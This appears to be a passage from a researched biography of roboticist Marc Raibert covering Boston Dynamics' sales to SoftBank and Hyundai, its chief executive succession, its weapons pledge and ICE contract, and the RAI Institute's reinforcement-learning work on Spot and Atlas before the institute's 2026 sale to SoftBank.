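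SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, agreed to buy Boston Dynamics in June 2017, again for an undisclosed price. SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, expected smart robots to drive the next stage of the information revolution. Raibert remained chief executive, and in his statement on the sale he spoke of creating "useful applications" as well as pushing the limits of what robots could do. Under SoftBank, Spot went from prototype to product and Raibert handed over the role of chief executive.

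Hyundai Motor Group agreed on December 11, 2020, to buy 80 percent of Boston Dynamics in a deal that valued the company at $1.1 billion. SoftBank kept the other 20 percent. According to SoftBank (2020), Hyundai wanted robots for warehouses and factories, service robots for tasks such as security and, later, humanoids that could care for hospital patients. The sale closed on June 21, 2021 (SoftBank, 2021). Raibert, by then chairman, hoped a carmaker's skills would make the robots cheaper and more reliable.

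Accounts of the price broadly agree, although their dollar figures differ. Eighty percent of $1.1 billion is $880 million, while Nam (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*, gives about 1 trillion won, or $674 million. The lower figure appears to come from converting at the 2026 exchange rate. In late 2020 a trillion won was worth roughly $900 million.

The 2020 agreement let SoftBank sell its remaining shares to Hyundai if Boston Dynamics had not listed on a US stock exchange. SoftBank used that option in July 2026, a few days before it expired. By then, Hyundai's further investments had reduced SoftBank's stake to 9.65 percent. Nam reported an estimated price of 500 billion won, about $340 million. Hyundai disclosed no terms and said it was reviewing the purchase under its internal procedures. Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston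 Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect* that Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, was to invest another 120 billion won of his own money and raise his stake from 22.5 to 25 percent.

The estimated price implies that the whole company is worth about 5.2 trillion won, while some securities firms value it at as much as 100 trillion won. Because the option's terms are private, its price may be a poor guide to what the shares would fetch on the market. But SoftBank's decision to sell is evidence against the highest estimates, or at least against a stock market listing soon, because an investor expecting either would have had good reason to keep its shares.

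### Military funding and the weapons pledge

The US military was the company's main backer before Google bought it, and Raibert said that Boston Dynamics became very good at winning DARPA money. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or to support others in doing so. The company made this commitment when Playter was chief executive, so it should not be read as a personal statement by Raibert. Critics object that even an unarmed robot can do harm if the wrong agency uses it. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced plans to buy Spots for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) through a Connecticut firm that adds robotic arms, thermal cameras and explosives sensors. The $1.3 million contract for four robots listed immigration enforcement and detention among their possible uses. About 300 employees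 petitioned the company to cancel the sale, calling ICE "a government agency that brutalizes civilians." A company spokesperson denied that the robots would support detentions or deportations and called the contract's wording "boilerplate." The sale does not appear to break the pledge, which covers weapons but does not restrict who can buy the robots.

### Raibert's successors

Biographies disagree about when Raibert stopped being chief executive. In January 2020 the company announced that he would become chairman and that Playter, its chief operating officer, would replace him, according to techyes' *Robot maker Boston Dynamics replaces CEO*. But Playter later said he had taken over in November 2019, according to *Boston Dynamics CEO talks profitability and the company’s next robots*. VentureBeat still interviewed Raibert as chief executive that month. November 2019 is the better date, and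 accounts that give 2020 probably follow the announcement.

Raibert stopped being chairman at some point between January 2021 and October 2026. *Marc Raibert on lessons learned from Atlas' dance skills* (Crowe, 2021) described him as chairman in January 2021. In his 2024 interview he said only that he was on the board and was otherwise "not officially connected" to the company. By October 2026 the chair was Jaehoon Chang, a vice chair of Hyundai Motor Group, according to INDIA New England News' *Boston Dynamics Appoints Rohit Prasad as Chief Executive Officer* (2026). CBMM's biography of Raibert, which calls him the company's founder and president, is out of date.

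Playter led the company until February 2026, when he retired after more than 30 years there. Amanda McMaster, the chief financial officer, took over temporarily, Wessling (2026) reported in *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down*. The chief operating officer and chief strategy officer also left, and the chief technology officer, Aaron Saunders, went to Google DeepMind, according to Jones (2026) in *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics*.

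Rohit Prasad became chief executive on October 7, 2026. He had spent 12 years at Amazon, where he helped turn the voice assistant Alexa into a mass-market product and later led the development of its Nova AI models. The company wants him to do something similar with robots, and it needs the revenue. Boston Dynamics lost about 8.5 billion yuan (roughly $1.2 billion) between 2021 and 2025, by Huxiu's count, nearly a third of it in 2025. Prasad's background is in AI software, whereas Raibert and Playter both came to the company from the Leg Laboratory.

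## The research institute since 2022, its sale to SoftBank, and Raibert's honors

Hyundai and Boston Dynamics announced the Boston Dynamics AI Institute in August 2022, with an initial investment of more than $400 million and Raibert as executive director. Its stated goal, as Ackermann (2022) reported in *Q&A*, was to solve the most important and difficult problems in creating advanced robots. According to the introduction to a 2022 interview with Raibert on the RAI Institute's website, the institute came about because he was becoming more interested in the long-term future of robots as Boston Dynamics turned to commercial products.

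Raibert described the institute as a place where talented people would work on fundamental problems with "sustained funding and excellent technical support." It was based in Kendall Square in Cambridge, near MIT, and planned to hire its own staff and work with universities and corporate laboratories. According to The Robot Report, its chief technology officer was Al Rizzi, who came from Boston Dynamics, where he had been chief scientist for nearly 17 years and had directed research on BigDog, WildCat and Spot.

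He also stayed on as chairman of Boston Dynamics, and TIME's 2023 profile still described him as chairman. If the profile was up to date, he stepped down between its publication and his February 2024 interview.

The institute has had three names. Hyundai said at the launch that the first might change once the institute was legally registered. By November 2024 it was called The AI Institute, and by February 5, 2025, it was the Robotics and AI Institute, or RAI Institute.

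### Four areas of work

The institute began with four research areas: cognitive AI, athletic AI, organic hardware design, and ethics and policy. Cognitive AI covers perception, reasoning and understanding what is going on around the robot. Athletic AI is closest to Raibert's earlier work on balance and movement.

Raibert thought cognition was the least advanced part of robotics. In an October 2024 talk, reported in Kirsner's *Marc Raibert on the Converging Fields of AI and Robotics* (2025), he said the field had made great progress in building robots and controlling their movements, but that robots' understanding of the world was about equal to a doorknob's or a toaster's. He had told TIME much the same a year earlier, adding that robots do what they are told but usually need a well-defined environment. BigDog, for example, needed a person to choose its route.

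Raibert said in his Lex Fridman Podcast interview that people who think robot hardware no longer needs innovation "are wrong," and that good hardware was part of the reason Boston Dynamics' robots moved so naturally.

Kate Darling is the institute's research lead for robotics, ethics and society. In a podcast introduced by A3, a trade association for the automation industry, she discussed empathy, labor and a story about Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur, from her latest book. These subjects concern how people respond to robots and how robots affect work, and they differ from the policy questions that the area's original name suggested. By 2025 the institute was calling the area "ethics related to robotics."

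### Teaching Spot to run

The institute's best-documented result is a faster Spot, which it achieved with reinforcement learning. In this method, a program learns to control a robot, usually a simulated one, by trying different movements, receiving a score for each attempt, and gradually adjusting itself to score higher. Engineers choose what to reward, such as matching a requested speed without falling, but they do not have to specify where each foot should land. Raibert's hoppers instead followed a foot-placement rule that he wrote himself.

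A robot trained in simulation can fall as often as necessary without breaking anything. But if the simulated floor has slightly too much grip, or the simulated motors respond slightly too quickly, the controller may learn movements that fail on a real machine. Roboticists call this problem the sim-to-real gap.

Researchers also needed access to Spot's joints to test a learned controller on the real robot. Boston Dynamics provided this in a research version of Spot and worked with the institute on a reinforcement learning kit, released in 2024. With the kit, Spot ran at 5.2 meters a second (about 11.5 miles an hour), according to Boston Dynamics' *Partnership will focus on using reinforcement learning* (2025). That is almost four times its normal speed of roughly 3 miles an hour.

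Both organizations deserve credit for the result. Boston Dynamics built the robot and opened up its controls, and a news story that Boston Dynamics reposted on its site credits the institute with the running. Raibert had already presented the result at a robotics conference in Rotterdam in the fall of 2024.

The speed is a record for Spot, not for legged robots. The Leg Laboratory's biped ran faster in the late 1980s, though it used a boom and an external pump, which Spot doesn't need. The result shows that Spot's hardware could run much faster than its standard controller allowed. A top speed gives little information about how often the robot falls, how long its battery lasts at that pace or how well it handles rough ground, which matter more to someone using Spot to inspect a factory.

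The same news story describes a bicycle that the institute was teaching to jump. A bicycle suits Raibert's interests because it has no stable stance and, like the hopper, stays up by moving its point of support back under its body as it starts to fall. It does this by steering instead of placing a foot.

### Atlas and the handling of objects

In February 2025 the institute and Boston Dynamics began working together on the electric Atlas. They planned to build a shared system for training the robot by reinforcement learning. They wanted to make agile movements learned in simulation work on the physical robot, combine walking with handling objects such as doors and levers, and have Atlas use its whole body for tasks such as moving heavy objects.

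The third aim is hard for conventional controllers. A person carrying a heavy box may brace it against the chest and shift their grip while walking, and each new contact changes the forces on the rest of the body. An engineer writing a controller by hand would have to decide in advance which parts of the body may touch the box and when. The partners hoped reinforcement learning could find workable combinations of contacts without such strict requirements.

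Raibert said the partnership was meant to provide access to "arguably the most sophisticated humanoid robot available." He expected the work to add to Atlas's skills and make new ones quicker to develop. Boston Dynamics promised periodic publications and demonstrations, but its announcement contained no results for Atlas.

In a later demonstration from the institute, many simulated robots learn to roll a tire at the same time. Each skill takes a few hours to learn on a single graphics processor, according to Le Fil Robotique. Rolling a tire is a good test because the tire keeps moving and can topple, so the robot cannot simply grip it and pause. The demonstration is evidence that training can require little computing power, but it does not show how well the skills work on a real machine.

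The arm in Raibert's 1977 doctoral thesis also improved through practice, but it had to make every practice movement physically. Simulation removes that requirement but introduces the sim-to-real gap.

### From Hyundai to SoftBank

On September 18, 2026, a news story reported that SoftBank had agreed to buy the institute from Hyundai. The story's opening lines, preserved on the job site Simplify's *Robotics and AI Institute* page, mention rumors going back a couple of months and a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. This group of federal agencies, led by the Treasury, examines whether foreign purchases threaten national security. The institute already had a foreign owner, as Hyundai is South Korean, but a sale to a Japanese buyer could still raise questions about who would control its technology.

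The rumors must have begun around July, when SoftBank moved to sell its last shares in Boston Dynamics to Hyundai. The two deals were thus in progress at about the same time, with Hyundai keeping the manufacturer and SoftBank taking the research laboratory. It is not publicly known whether the companies negotiated them together.

Money may have been one reason for the sale. Le Fil Robotique cited several unnamed sources who said the institute had spent its original $400 million. If so, the "sustained funding" Raibert had described at the launch lasted about four years, and the institute spent around $100 million a year, a large sum for an organization with no significant product revenue. Hyundai may still have been willing to pay for more.

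The sale was complete by November 24, 2026, according to a single Robot Report story, which Le Fil Robotique summarized by machine and published without a human check. The companies did not disclose the price, and SoftBank declined to comment. This evidence is weaker than that for the sales of Boston Dynamics, which the buyers and sellers announced themselves, but the September report of an agreement makes the account plausible. If the sale did close, the US review did not block it.

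At the time of the sale, the institute also had a site in Zurich and was advertising 24 jobs in fields including robot learning, simulation and hardware engineering. SoftBank had already invested in many robotics companies, including Skild AI, which develops general-purpose AI models for robots. Skild AI could be a natural partner for the institute, but the two had announced no joint work.

The sale complicates the Atlas research. When that project began, Hyundai controlled both the institute and Boston Dynamics, so the two could share a valuable robot without helping a competitor. They now have different owners, both with large ambitions in robotics. Boston Dynamics could continue the partnership by contract, but it now has more reason to be careful about what it shares.

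Raibert's position is also unsettled. Before the sale, he was the institute's executive director and was responsible for its research strategy, according to its biography of him. The November account identifies him as the founder but mentions no role for him under SoftBank. It also leaves open whether the institute will keep its independence and research priorities. Raibert previously worked for SoftBank as chief executive of Boston Dynamics.

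### Billions of humanoids

While the sale was pending, Raibert spoke at the AI Everything event in Abu Dhabi. Asked about Elon Musk's goal for Tesla to produce billions of humanoid robots within five years, he answered "probably not" and said industry expectations were too optimistic, according to Haberler's *Boston Dynamics kurucusu Raibert, Tesla'nın robot hedefi için 'muhtemelen hayır' dedi* (2026).

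The arithmetic supports Raibert's doubt. Making even one billion robots in five years would require an average of 200 million a year. Hyundai's planned Atlas plant would have capacity for 30,000 a year, so the industry would need more than 6,600 plants of that size, all running from the first year. Tesla competes with the company Raibert founded, so he is not a neutral judge of it. But his doubt extended to the whole industry, including the companies that were funding his research or were about to.

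### Honors

Professional bodies have honored Raibert at several points in his career, and Boston University lists most of the awards:

- Founding fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society
- Member of the US National Academy of Engineering, 2008
- Pioneer in Robotics, from the engineering society IEEE, 2022
- Engelberger Award in Technology, 2022, which A3 presents
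- *TIME* magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI, 2023
- IEEE Robotics and Automation Award, which he was about to receive when the university published its biography, some time after the *TIME* list

The Robot Hall of Fame admitted two of Raibert's machines, the one-legged hopper in 2008 and BigDog in 2012. Carnegie Mellon, where he developed the hopper, created the hall.

The academy elected Raibert before Boston Dynamics had sold any Spot robots, so it cannot have been rewarding commercial success. The two 2022 awards came in the year the institute opened, too early to reflect its research. The *TIME* profile did cover the institute, but it focused on what Raibert hoped to do there.

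The honors are good evidence that other engineers consider his work on legged robots important, and that they did so well before it made money. They show little about how much of that work was his alone, because individual prizes leave out colleagues such as Ben Brown, Jessica Hodgins and Martin Buehler.
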